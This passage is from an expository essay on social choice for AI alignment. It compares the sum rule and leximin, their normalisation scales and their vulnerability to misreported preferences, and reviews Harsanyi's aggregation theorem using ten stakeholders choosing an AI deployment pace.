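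Some theorists defend this way of weighing people. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive relative utilitarianism from axioms that include an impartiality condition, which requires collective indifference when two people want opposite things with equal strength and nobody else cares. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, describe a planner's weights as rates of exchange between the probabilities of different people's favourite alternatives. Relative utilitarianism sets that rate at one to one, because moving a percentage point of probability from anyone's worst alternative to their best adds 0.01 to the total. Both accounts explain what equal influence means on this scale, but a cautious stakeholder could still object that her worst alternative is worse than other people's.

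On the policy scale, the cautious stakeholders' range of 0.09 and the tenth stakeholder's range of 0.60 both become 1. Moving from Hold to Staged now lowers each cautious person's utility by 0.176 and raises the tenth's by 0.457, so three cautious people are enough to outweigh the tenth.

Switching from the outcome scale to another scale can change how much one unit of the tenth's utility counts relative to one unit of a cautious person's. Call this relative weight w. Under the sum rule, Staged beats Hold if 0.274w is more than 0.142, and it beats Fast if 0.326w is less than 0.668. The rule therefore picks Hold if w is below about 0.52, Fast if w is above about 2.05, and Staged in between.

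| Scale | Relative weight of the tenth stakeholder | Sum rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| Range, over outcomes | 1 | Staged |
| Variance, over outcomes | 1.12 | Staged |
| Worst outcome 0, utilities adding up to 1 | 1.53 | Staged |
| Variance, over policies | 0.16 | Hold |
| Range, over policies | 0.15 | Hold |

When utilities are scaled over outcomes, the variance scale gives the tenth person slightly more weight than the range scale does, because the tenth's utilities of 0, 0.3 and 1 have a smaller standard deviation (0.419) than the others' utilities of 0, 0.99 and 1 (0.469). For these ten people, choosing between range and variance makes little difference, but choosing between outcomes and policies changes the tenth's weight about sevenfold.

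### Influence under leximin

Differences in score have no such role under leximin. With three outcomes and an agreed best and worst, people's scores for a policy differ only because their utilities for S differ, so whoever has the lowest utility for S has the lowest score, or ties for it, under every policy. Leximin on the outcome scale therefore chooses that person's favourite policy. Everyone else's preferences can only break ties, so even a million cautious people would not change the choice of Fast.

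Leximin would also pick Fast if the tenth's utility for S were well above 0.3. It picks Fast if the lowest utility anyone assigns to S is below about 0.86, Staged if it is between 0.86 and 0.95, and Hold if it is higher. One person who would accept a 15% chance of disaster to escape slow progress would therefore be enough to impose Fast on everyone else.

Leximin protects people with low scores, even when they are the majority. Suppose nine people urgently need the gain and one is cautious. Leximin on the outcome scale still picks Fast, because the cautious person's lowest score is 0.90 and the others score less than that under Hold and Staged. This result illustrates Fleurbaey and Zuber's objection that the 0-to-1 scale treats cautious people as better off.

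Bargaining theorists have known of a similar result since 1981. According to Kibris (2002), a bargainer does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if the opponent becomes more risk-averse while ranking the sure outcomes as before. This solution resembles relative leximin for two people because it gives each bargainer the same share of their possible gain, measured from no agreement (0) to their best deal (1).

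On the policy scale, leximin favours a middle policy. Hold and Fast each leave someone at 0, so any policy that everyone places strictly between their best and worst beats both. A middle policy would still come first even if it scored only 0.01 for the tenth. This result holds for any group whose members have opposite favourites, provided that such a middle policy exists.

Group size matters a great deal under the sum rule. In the next table, the number of cautious people varies, but there is always one person like the tenth.

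| Cautious people | Sum, outcomes | Sum, policies | Leximin, outcomes | Leximin, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Fast | Staged | Fast | Staged |
| 3 or 4 | Fast | Hold | Fast | Staged |
| 5 to 17 | Staged | Hold | Fast | Staged |
| 18 or more | Hold | Hold | Fast | Staged |

The boundaries between the rows depend on the invented utilities and probabilities. With other numbers, a large enough majority would still get its preferred policy under the sum rule, but its size would still make no difference under leximin.

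### Outcomes and policies that nobody would choose

Suppose the developer adds a fourth outcome, E, to the reference set, although none of the three policies could produce it. The cautious stakeholders find E far worse than disaster, so their new scale puts E at 0, D at 0.6 and G still at 1. The tenth stakeholder considers E exactly as bad as D, so that stakeholder's scores stay the same. For the cautious stakeholders, every difference among the old outcomes shrinks to 40% of its former size, which raises the tenth's relative weight to 2.5.

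| With E in the reference set | Hold | Staged | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cautious stakeholder | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.96 |
| The tenth stakeholder | 0.30 | 0.574 | 0.90 |
| Total | 9.26 | 9.48 | **9.54** |

The sum rule now picks Fast, the policy with the highest chance of disaster, because nine people dread E, which cannot happen. If only the tenth person dreaded E and the other nine considered it no worse than D, the tenth's relative weight would be 0.4, and the sum rule would pick Hold. If everyone dreaded E equally, all ten scales would stretch by the same amount and Staged would stay first.

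The size of the effect depends on these numbers. Fast overtakes Staged only if D rises above about 0.51 on the cautious stakeholders' scale. But under range normalisation, adding something outside a person's existing range always reduces that person's influence over the alternatives already there.

Leximin picks Fast in both cases, but its choice can change if a stakeholder considers some unattainable outcome better than G. Suppose one cautious stakeholder values such an outcome so highly that G falls to 0.5 on her scale, while nobody else considers it better than G. Her scores for Hold, Staged and Fast become 0.495, 0.487 and 0.45. The lowest scores in the group are then 0.30 for Hold, 0.487 for Staged and 0.45 for Fast, so leximin picks Staged, which she prefers to Fast.

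On the policy scale, adding a policy can have the same kind of effect. Suppose the menu also includes Rush, which has equal chances of disaster and great gain, and which nobody ranks first. Its expected utility is 0.5 for everyone. For the cautious stakeholders, this is lower than the expected utility of any other policy, so their range grows from 0.09 to 0.49. The tenth stakeholder prefers Rush to Hold, so that stakeholder's range stays the same.

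| With Rush on the menu | Hold | Staged | Fast | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cautious stakeholder | 1 | 0.968 | 0.816 | 0 |
| The tenth stakeholder | 0 | 0.457 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Total | 9.00 | **9.17** | 8.35 | 0.33 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.457 | **0.816** | 0 |

The sum rule switches from Hold to Staged, and leximin switches from Staged to Fast. Peitler and Schlag's axioms for a menu-based scale allow both changes, since they require a stable ranking only when a new alternative falls within everyone's existing range. A developer who wanted a riskier policy could therefore get it chosen by proposing a worse alternative.

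Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that some dependence on other alternatives is unavoidable. To say that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does, we have to know how both compare x and y with other alternatives. Their argument is a convincing reason to put something besides x and y in the reference set, but it gives no reason to include E or Rush.

### Who gains by misreporting?

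So far, the ten stakeholders have reported their utilities honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, reviews AI alignment as a social choice problem under five themes, including manipulation of feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives two small examples in which the same lie succeeds against both the sum rule and maximin.

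In the first, two people must choose between answers a and b. Answer a contains half a unit of each of two features, and b contains three quarters of a unit of the first feature and none of the second. One person values only the first feature and the other only the second, so the totals are 1 for a and 0.75 for b, and the sum rule picks a. Suppose the first person claims to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first. Her reported utility for a falls to 0, which lowers a's total to 0.5, so the sum rule picks b and her true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not normalise the utilities here, but the lie would still work if we scaled each person's weights to unit length.

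In the example for maximin, the second person gives each feature a weight of one half. Answer a is worth 0.5 to both people, and answer b is worth 0.375 to the second person, so maximin picks a. After the same lie, the lowest reported utility is 0 for a and 0.375 for b, so maximin picks b.

One cautious stakeholder can similarly sway leximin on the outcome scale by misreporting her preferences. She reports that slow progress is best (1), disaster is worst (0) and great gain is hardly better than disaster (0.05). Her reported scores are then 1 for Hold, 0.58 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.60 for Staged and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for Fast. Fast now has the lowest minimum of any policy, and leximin picks Staged, whose lowest score is still the tenth's 0.574. She would do even better with an absurd report that disaster is best (1), slow progress is 0.4 and great gain is worst (0). Her reported scores would then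 be 0.252 for Staged and 0.10 for Fast, and leximin would pick Hold, her true favourite.

The same kind of lie can work under the sum rule. If one cautious stakeholder reports slow progress as 1 and great gain as 0.6, the totals become 9.22 for Hold, 9.19 for Staged and 8.64 for Fast, so she gets Hold instead of Staged. The tenth stakeholder, who wants Fast, can't get it by lying. No report on the 0-to-1 scale can put Fast more than 0.58 above Staged for one person, and the other nine, reporting honestly, favour Staged by 0.668 in total.

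The blog post *Lying in negotiations* claims more generally that if one of two bargainers knows the other's utilities, she can predict which agreement would follow from any preferences she might fake, and then fake the ones that lead to the agreement she likes best. The stakeholder who called disaster her best outcome used this strategy.

In a larger group, a single liar has less effect under the sum rule but not under leximin. With 900 cautious people and 100 like the tenth, Staged leads Hold by 13.18, and a cautious liar can reduce that lead by at most 0.404, so it would take 33 such liars to change the result. Under leximin, one person can still rule out Fast by claiming to find great gain almost as bad as disaster.

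These lies all misstate the order of the outcomes. Suppose instead that everyone knows great gain is best and disaster is worst for all stakeholders, so people can lie only about slow progress. Leximin on the outcome scale then chooses the policy that ranks highest under the lowest reported utility for slow progress. If that report is honest, the person who made it already gets their favourite policy. Anyone else can change the result only by reporting an even lower utility. That can lead only to a policy with less chance of slow progress, which they would like no better. So nobody gains by lying, for any number of people and any set of policies over the three outcomes.

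The sum rule has no such protection. If there were five or six cautious people instead of nine, honest reports would lead to Staged, but the tenth person could get Fast by claiming that slow progress was as bad as disaster. With nine cautious people, misreporting S happens not to change the choice. Even if the nine reported S as 1 and the tenth reported it as 0, Staged would still lead, with 9.22 to 9.00 for each of the others.

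In *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, Sobel (2001) studies how people divide a stock of goods by relative utilitarianism when everyone can lie and each person picks the best lie given everyone else's. Each person announces a utility function, which must rise with consumption and cannot be risk-loving. Sobel shows that one possible result is the division people would reach if they had equal budgets and traded at market prices, with a technical limit on what each could buy. Under further conditions, divisions of this kind are the only results in which nobody uses a random strategy. Sobel had reached a similar result in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) for two people under a class of bargaining solutions that includes Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

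This is reassuring, because people's lies lead to a division that many would consider fair, but it depends on having goods to divide. An AI developer who chooses a single deployment policy applies it to everyone, and the stakeholders cannot trade shares of it.

### What would it cost to make honesty safe?

A rule is strategy-proof if no one can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategy-proof way of learning from k people's feedback achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total utility.

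The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a strategy-proof voting rule can select at least three options, and voters may rank the options in any order, one voter must be a dictator whose favourite always wins. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worth 1 to her and 0 to everyone else, and another option is worth almost 1 to her and 1 to everyone else. The rule then selects an option with a total utility of 1, although the other option has a total of almost k. A version of the theorem for rules that involve chance gives the same limit. The utilities in the proof already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation does not avoid this limit.

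Restricting what people may prefer can prevent or limit manipulation. Leximin was safe in the ten-person example when everyone knew the best and worst outcomes, because people could then disagree only about S. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a different restriction, assuming that the developer can set each feature of the system's behaviour independently. Their method estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature and takes the median of those weights, with an allowance for estimation errors. Someone who already wants more of a feature than the median person cannot move the median by exaggerating. Estimation errors still leave some room for manipulation, but it shrinks as people provide more comparisons.

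They also report that the method approaches the largest possible total as the group and the data grow. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average in a large group, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of lopsided ones. If 90% of people have a utility of 0.99 for slow progress and the other 10% have 0.3, the median is 0.99 in a group of any size, while the average is 0.921. Choosing by the median would give Hold, while choosing by the average, which agrees with the sum rule, would give Staged. A median rule removes the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how strongly people feel, so the urgent need of the 10% has no effect on the choice.

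*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee. It measures each group's success by the probability that the system gives the group's favourite answer. Its method limits how much a group can gain by lying, but is not fully strategy-proof. A group's best strategy always includes naming its true favourite.

A random dictatorship also rewards honesty. It selects one person by lottery, with chances fixed in advance, and adopts that person's favourite policy. A stakeholder's report affects the outcome only if she wins the lottery, and in that case she does best by reporting truthfully. For the ten stakeholders, this gives a 90% chance of Hold and a 10% chance of Fast. The expected total on the outcome scale is 9.19, which is less than Hold's 9.21 or Staged's 9.34. The lottery never selects Staged, the compromise policy, because nobody ranks it first.

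Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study random dictatorship for AI systems that answer many questions, where each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They show that it belongs to a larger family of strategy-proof rules, which settle each question separately by some form of vote. Each vote records which of two answers a person prefers but not how strongly. A developer doesn't have to hold a lottery, because a single model that answers partly at random can give each person the same expected utility as the lottery would, exactly or as closely as we like.

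Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback comes close to a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the trained model has the same expected effects as one if developers pool everyone's comparisons, each rater always chooses the answer they prefer, and each rater's share of the labels is the same for every question. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that existing methods are open to manipulation, but they examined methods that estimate each person's utilities and then combine them. Under those methods, people can benefit from exaggerating. Developers who replace pooled feedback with an explicit sum or maximin rule may therefore give people a new reason to lie.

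Wojtowicz and colleagues do not normalise utilities, so in their setting random dictatorship can do even worse than the 1/k limit. If a few people care enormously about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, the lottery will usually follow the majority, and the total can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible one. But in each of four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, the researchers found that random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best total. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mainly about how much things mattered, so most people's favourites were similar. The 2,387 raters in the language model data often wanted opposite things, and some of them did worse than if the system had chosen between answers at random. This happened under random dictatorship,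 pooled feedback and the sum rule.

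## What are the arguments for adding utilities?

A group's ranking of policies could come from a sum of utilities, a product, a minimum or something more complicated. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a sum in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem derives a weighted sum from three premises, none of which mentions adding.

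### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The premises concern preferences over lotteries:

- Every person's preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) conditions.
- The collective preference, which might belong to a planner, an impartial observer or an AI system, meets the same four conditions.
- The collective preference respects the strong Pareto principle: it follows any preference that nobody opposes, and is indifferent when everyone is.

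Take any vNM utilities uᵢ for the people and any vNM utility U for the collective. There are then positive weights wᵢ and a constant c such that, for every lottery p,

U(p) = w₁u₁(p) + w₂u₂(p) + … + wₙuₙ(p) + c.

Two stakeholders, a cautious one and the tenth, are enough to show why. Both have a utility of 0 for disaster (D) and 1 for great gain (G), but for slow progress (S) the cautious one has a utility of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.3. Both prefer G to D, so the collective does too, and we can set its utilities for D and G at 0 and 1. We can write s for its utility for S. If s were 0.995, the collective would prefer S to a gamble with a 0.993 chance of G and otherwise D, although both people prefer the gamble. If s were 0.2, it would prefer a gamble with a 0.25 chance of G and otherwise D to S, although both people prefer S. The Pareto principle therefore requires s to be between 0.3 and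 0.99, and every number in that interval is a weighted average of the two people's utilities for S.

In the general argument, each lottery is represented by a point whose coordinates are the two people's expected utilities. If two lotteries share a point, both people are indifferent between them, so the collective is indifferent too. Its utility therefore depends only on the point. A coin toss between two lotteries lies halfway between their points. Because the collective also ranks lotteries by expected utility, its utility for the coin toss is halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries. The same reasoning applies to mixtures in any other proportion, so the graph of the collective's utility over these points must be a flat surface, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + c. Under the strong Pareto principle, the surface rises with either person's utility, so both weights are positive. Harsanyi assumed only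 that the collective is indifferent whenever everyone is, which still gives a weighted sum but allows negative weights.

Peitler and Schlag note that Harsanyi's proof contains a mistake, which later authors repaired. According to *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024), Harsanyi also relied on an unstated assumption, now known as Independent Prospects, that for each person there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Without this assumption, a weighted sum still represents the collective preference, but more than one set of weights may do so. The nine cautious stakeholders all have the same preferences, so collective choices depend only on their combined weight and cannot reveal how it is divided among them.

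Small departures from the Pareto principle make little difference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a collective preference that nearly respects the principle is close to one given by a weighted sum of utilities. Disagreement about probabilities is a bigger problem because the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on them.

### What the weights can be

The theorem does not fix the weights. If we double one person's utilities and halve that person's weight, the collective ranking stays the same, so a weight has no meaning until we choose a scale. Even on the 0-to-1 scale, the premises allow any positive weights. For the ten stakeholders, the collective utility of slow progress can therefore be any number between 0.3 and 0.99. This range includes the thresholds of about 0.86 and 0.95 that separate Fast, Staged and Hold, so all three policies are compatible with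 Harsanyi's premises. Equal weights give a utility of 0.921, which makes Staged the best policy.

The weights may also change when people's preferences change. Börgers and Choo point out that a planner could give almost no weight to someone whose preferences show "bad taste", or protect minorities by giving extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which Greaves describes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In it, an impartial observer doesn't know which member of society she will be and has an equal chance of being any of them. If she obeys the vNM conditions, she ranks policies by the average of people's utilities. For the ten stakeholders on the 0-to-1 scale, she would choose Staged, which also has the highest sum. But she first needs a common scale for comparing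 a cautious person's life under slow progress with the tenth stakeholder's. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximin.

### Axioms for equal weights

Karni and Weymark keep Harsanyi's premises, assume Independent Prospects and add their impartiality axiom. Under this axiom, two opposite preferences of equal strength cancel out if everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference as the difference between two utilities on the 0-to-1 scale. For example, the cautious stakeholder prefers slow progress to a gamble with a 0.645 chance of great gain by 0.99 − 0.645 = 0.345, and the tenth stakeholder prefers the gamble by 0.645 − 0.3 = 0.345. If these two are the whole group, the collective must be indifferent, so its utility for slow progress is 0.645, the unweighted average of 0.99 and 0.3.

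In the general case, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the collective maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose person j gains d in moving from lottery q to lottery p, person k loses d, and everyone else is indifferent. Impartiality requires wⱼd − wₖd = 0, so the two weights are equal. Independent Prospects guarantees that such a pair of lotteries exists for any two people, so all the weights are equal.

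Most of the ethical content is in the choice of how to measure strength. If we measured it on the variance scale, the same proof would give equal weights on that scale instead. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their choice is a normative judgement. It treats people as though they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Karni and Weymark give three reasons for it, all of which they call contentious: differences in probability are a natural measure of strength, vNM utilities make lotteries easy to evaluate, and two claims of equal strength stay equal when we mix the same lotteries in other proportions.

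Börgers and Choo avoid a direct measure of strength by looking at how a planner would choose for many different sets of preferences. Those choices reveal the planner's rates of exchange between different people's probabilities, and so their relative weights on the 0-to-1 scale. Börgers and Choo then add three axioms to the Pareto principle:

- Separability: the rate of exchange between two people depends only on their own preferences. Each person's weight can then depend on that person's preferences but not on anyone else's, so the planner can't give people extra weight for being in a minority.
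- Invariance: suppose everyone except Ann is indifferent among a, b and c, and Ann ranks b between the other two. Some gamble between a and c is then exactly as good as b for everyone, which makes b redundant. If Ann comes to like b more or less, but still ranks it between a and c, her rates of exchange with other people stay the same.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's preferences exchanges their weights, so nobody counts for more because of who they are.

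Börgers and Choo call Separability their key axiom, but Invariance selects the 0-to-1 scale. Variance normalisation satisfies the Pareto principle, Separability and Anonymity. It violates Invariance because changing Ann's utility for b changes her standard deviation and therefore her weight. Under Invariance, such a change must leave her weight the same. Börgers and Choo use a series of these changes, one alternative at a time, to turn any preference in their domain into any other. A person's weight therefore cannot depend on their preferences, and Anonymity makes everyone's weight equal.

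The result requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people. Börgers and Choo find that many alternatives plausible, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens. They also exclude some sets of preferences, including any in which two people want exactly the same things. They aim to describe what a planner's choices reveal and do not argue that a planner ought to follow the axioms, so anyone who uses their result to defend the sum rule has to supply that argument.

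Dhillon and Mertens had earlier used similar axioms. They started with Arrow's conditions and weakened the independence condition so that the collective ranking could respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Their weakened condition also treats certain alternatives as redundant. They argue that a change like Ann's does not alter which combinations of expected utility are attainable, so it changes nothing relevant to welfare. This is persuasive if expected utilities are all that matters, but less so to someone who thinks that a person's influence should depend on how many outcomes matter to them, which is part of the case for variance normalisation.

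Dhillon and Mertens combine this condition with anonymity, a weak monotonicity condition (roughly, if someone comes to favour an option, that should not count against it) and continuity, which limits how abruptly the collective preference can change when people's preferences change. Börgers and Choo explain that continuity is essential because without it, a person's weight could depend on how many others share exactly the same preferences. Each of the nine cautious stakeholders could then count for less because there are nine of them.

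### Do vNM utilities measure welfare?

Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that represent preferences over lotteries. Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that these numbers may not measure well-being, and John Weymark later made the objection precise. The vNM conditions only restrict how a person ranks lotteries. If expected utility represents that ranking, so does its square root or any other increasing function of it, and the conditions don't identify any of these functions as the person's well-being.

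Suppose everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Raising one person's well-being from 0 to 0.25 then adds as much to Harsanyi's sum (0.5) as raising another person's from 0.25 to 1. The sum therefore gives more weight to people who are badly off, which is prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism.

Greaves defends Harsanyi against his critics, whose complaint she calls "a semantic storm in a teacup". In her view, the early utilitarians' concept of well-being let them say that one life went better than another, but it didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi chose a precise scale and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that scale.

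Her reply shows that Harsanyi didn't confuse two quantities, but it doesn't show that his scale is the best one. Francis Edgeworth, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, proposed counting the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can notice. On that scale, slow progress might be worth 0.5 to a stakeholder who is cautious only because they hate gambling.

However, using that scale can lead a planner to override everyone's preferences. Suppose all ten stakeholders were cautious and slow progress gave each of them a well-being of 0.5, with disaster at 0 and great gain at 1. The expected total would be 5 for Hold and 9 for Fast, so a planner who maximised it would choose Fast, although all ten rank it last. Harsanyi's premises rule this out. A developer who wants to respect people's own attitudes to risk therefore has a good reason to add vNM utilities, whether or not those utilities measure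 welfare.

### Equality and large losses

Under the sum rule, only total utility matters, so giving two people 0.5 each is as good as giving one of them 1 and the other 0. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the rule by arguing that people's utilities already include the benefits of equality. If extra money matters less to people as they get richer, adding utilities favours an equal division of money. A separate term for equality could lead an AI system to make a choice that everyone opposes.

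For example, suppose X is a coin toss that gives one of two people a utility of 1 and the other 0, while Y gives both 0.45 for certain. Each person's expected utility from X is 0.5, so both prefer it. If the system values each outcome at the total utility minus the gap between the two people's utilities, either result of the toss is worth 0 and Y is worth 0.9, so the system chooses Y even though both people prefer X. An egalitarian can answer that the two people agree on X only because neither knows who will lose. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries.

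Another objection to the sum rule is that small gains to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. If eighteen cautious people share the decision with the tenth stakeholder, the sum rule chooses Hold over Staged, although each cautious person gains only 0.016 and the tenth stakeholder loses 0.274. A defender can reply that if such gains can never add up to outweigh the loss, one person's claim must prevail over any number of others, as it does when leximin chooses Fast against the preferences of a million cautious people.

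Harsanyi's theorem would also allow a planner to protect the tenth stakeholder with a larger weight, but the axioms that make the weights equal rule this out. Separability prevents a planner from favouring the tenth for being outnumbered, and continuity in Dhillon and Mertens's system prevents each cautious person's weight from falling as the number of cautious people grows. So the objection seriously challenges the case for equal weights but does little to weaken Harsanyi's theorem.

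The philosopher Robert Nozick described the opposite problem, a "utility monster" that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, so the sum rule gives it everything. The LessWrong post suggests multiplying the monster's utility by a small number. Range normalisation does this automatically, but it again relies on a choice of weights that Harsanyi's premises don't determine.

### Must a group obey the vNM conditions?

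Leximin on expected utilities respects the Pareto principle but is not a weighted sum, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must violate the vNM conditions. Some critics accept those conditions for individuals but see no reason to impose them on a group.

A commenter on the LessWrong post gives an example with two agents. One has a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same utility function for staples. Without an AI system, they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. If the AI system must not lower either agent's expected utility, it can't choose paperclips or staples for certain, because one agent would drop from 0.3 to 0, but it can toss a coin and give each agent 0.5. A collective that obeys the vNM conditions can't prefer the coin toss to both certain outcomes, because its utility for the toss is the average of its utilities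 for the two. Leximin prefers the coin toss because the lowest expected utility is 0.5 with the toss and 0 with either certain outcome. Peter Diamond made a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967, in the earliest of the works on distribution that *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists.

Another commenter rejects the requirement that nobody be made worse off, because it would protect a kidnapper who benefits from holding someone captive. Another reply is that the agents could toss the coin first and then build whichever AI system it selected. Each possible system would obey the vNM conditions, and both agents would still have an expected utility of 0.5. The first commenter finds this unsatisfying because the agents have to work out the compromise themselves, and neither system's preferences reflect it. In practice, an agent who could predict that the system would favour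 the other side would also have a reason to shut the project down.

The LessWrong post treats the vNM conditions as necessary for any rational agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this even for individuals, and argue that an AI system can have preferences that are consistent within each situation without any single utility function. The case for the conditions seems even weaker for a group. Its members may reasonably care that each of them gets a chance, and a rule that averages over lotteries ignores that concern unless people's utilities for the outcomes already include it.

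### The theorem in AI alignment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017) and Abram Demski (2018), write that AI researchers who argue for combining everyone's preferences usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem. These researchers put an AI system in the place of the collective and conclude that the system must maximise a weighted sum of the utilities of the people it serves.

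The LessWrong post applies this argument to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should do what humanity would want on reflection. The post also shows that the system can't have strict preferences of its own, even about things that matter to nobody else. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B but the system strictly prefers B, and everyone prefers outcome C to outcome D. One lottery gives A, with a tiny chance of C instead. Another gives B, with the same chance of D instead. Everyone prefers the first lottery, but if the chance is small enough, the system still prefers the second, so it overrules a unanimous preference. A commenter replied that someone who dislikes the theorem's conclusion can reject one of its premises.

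Researchers have also used the theorem to combine objectives that differ in how much they value the future. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that the combined reward for such objectives can't depend only on the present situation. If one person discounts the future heavily and another hardly at all, the patient person's interests make up a growing share of the original weighted sum as time passes, so the system has to take the past into account to keep following that sum.

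Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the theorem's logic but doubt that it determines what developers should build. One problem is that developers may collect the wrong preferences. For example, most users may say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers measures enjoyment and leaves out the copyright holders' claims, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that those holders might get a veto. Likewise, if most people who label training data don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, the majority's labels will produce a harmful system. A defender of the sum rule could accept these points and collect better data.

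Other objections concern the aim of maximising humanity's total utility. People who cannot compare certain options have no vNM utilities to add. Finding the best policy for everyone would take too much computation, and developers who answer to investors and governments have little incentive to build an impartial system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a small group would choose the weights, because people are unlikely to agree on how to compare their preferences. This objection is harder to answer, since Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights and the axioms that do rest on disputed ethical judgements.

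The norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer could be ones that stakeholders actually negotiate or ones they would agree on if they negotiated. The researchers expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Where people can't agree, each side could often run its own system, if the systems had little effect on anyone else. But how fast a developer deploys a powerful system affects all ten stakeholders, and the researchers acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous in such cases. They hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. Such a standard might exclude Fast, with its 10% chance of disaster, but the stakeholders would still have to choose between Hold and Staged.

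## What are the arguments for leximin?

One argument for leximin is that the sum rule lets many small gains outweigh one person's large loss. For example, eighteen cautious people get Hold at the tenth stakeholder's expense, though each of them would have a much smaller complaint under Staged than the tenth has under Hold. If we think a group should settle conflicts by comparing people's complaints one at a time, adding up the eighteen small ones seems unfair.

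Another argument for leximin is that helping people matters more the worse off they are. Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst off, which can conflict with comparing people's complaints. Suppose that replacing policy X with policy Y raises one person's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers another's from 0.9 to 0.3. The second person has six times as much at stake, and so the larger complaint, but leximin picks Y because the first person is worse off under both policies. Comparing complaints supports leximin only if we measure each complaint from the person's own best outcome instead of from the other policy. On the 0-to-1 scale, someone with a score of 0.2 falls 0.8 short of their best outcome, so relative leximin always makes the largest shortfall as small as possible.

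### Rawls's maximin

John Rawls made priority for the worst off famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he did not propose it as a way to combine preferences. His difference principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it, requires inequalities of income, wealth, powers and prerogatives to make the least advantaged members of society better off than they would be under any other economic system. According to *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, Rawls thought that utilitarians were wrong to maximise utility instead of "primary social goods", such as income and rights, which people need whatever else they want. He was also choosing a society's basic institutions, and he put equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity ahead of the difference principle. A developer who applies leximin to ten people's utilities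 to choose a deployment policy faces a quite different problem, and can't simply rely on Rawls's arguments.

The best known of those arguments puts people in the position of Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know which member of society she will be. Rawls thought they would choose to make the worst position in society as good as possible. Harsanyi objected in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin often recommends "wholly unacceptable practical decisions" under uncertainty. For example, a stakeholder who applied maximin to her own prospects would compare only the policies' worst outcomes, so she would choose Hold over Staged even if Staged's chance of disaster were one in a billion.

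In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already called maximin as a criterion of equity and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. The ten stakeholders illustrate the difference, because leximin compares their expected utilities and so, on the outcome scale, picks Fast, the policy with the highest chance of disaster. Harsanyi's objection weakens the argument from ignorance of one's place, but it doesn't refute leximin as a way to treat people whose interests conflict.

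The argument from ignorance is also strongest where people have no probabilities. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, imagine two researchers who would make the same choice of workplace in sun or rain. If they share a forecast and average their utilities over the weather, the sum rule preserves that choice. If they have no forecast and each judges a workplace by their own lower utility across sun and rain, maximin preserves it. The ten stakeholders all accept the same probabilities, so their situation is closer to the case with a shared forecast, which suits the sum rule.

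### Hammond's equity condition

In the 1970s, economists found a way to argue for leximin without asking what people would choose in ignorance. Peter Hammond proposed a condition about conflicts between two people, i and j, when everyone else is equally well off under both options. If

uᵢ(y) < uᵢ(x) < uⱼ(x) < uⱼ(y),

then x is better than y. Person i is worse off than j under both options, so i's preference decides, however little i gains and however much j loses.

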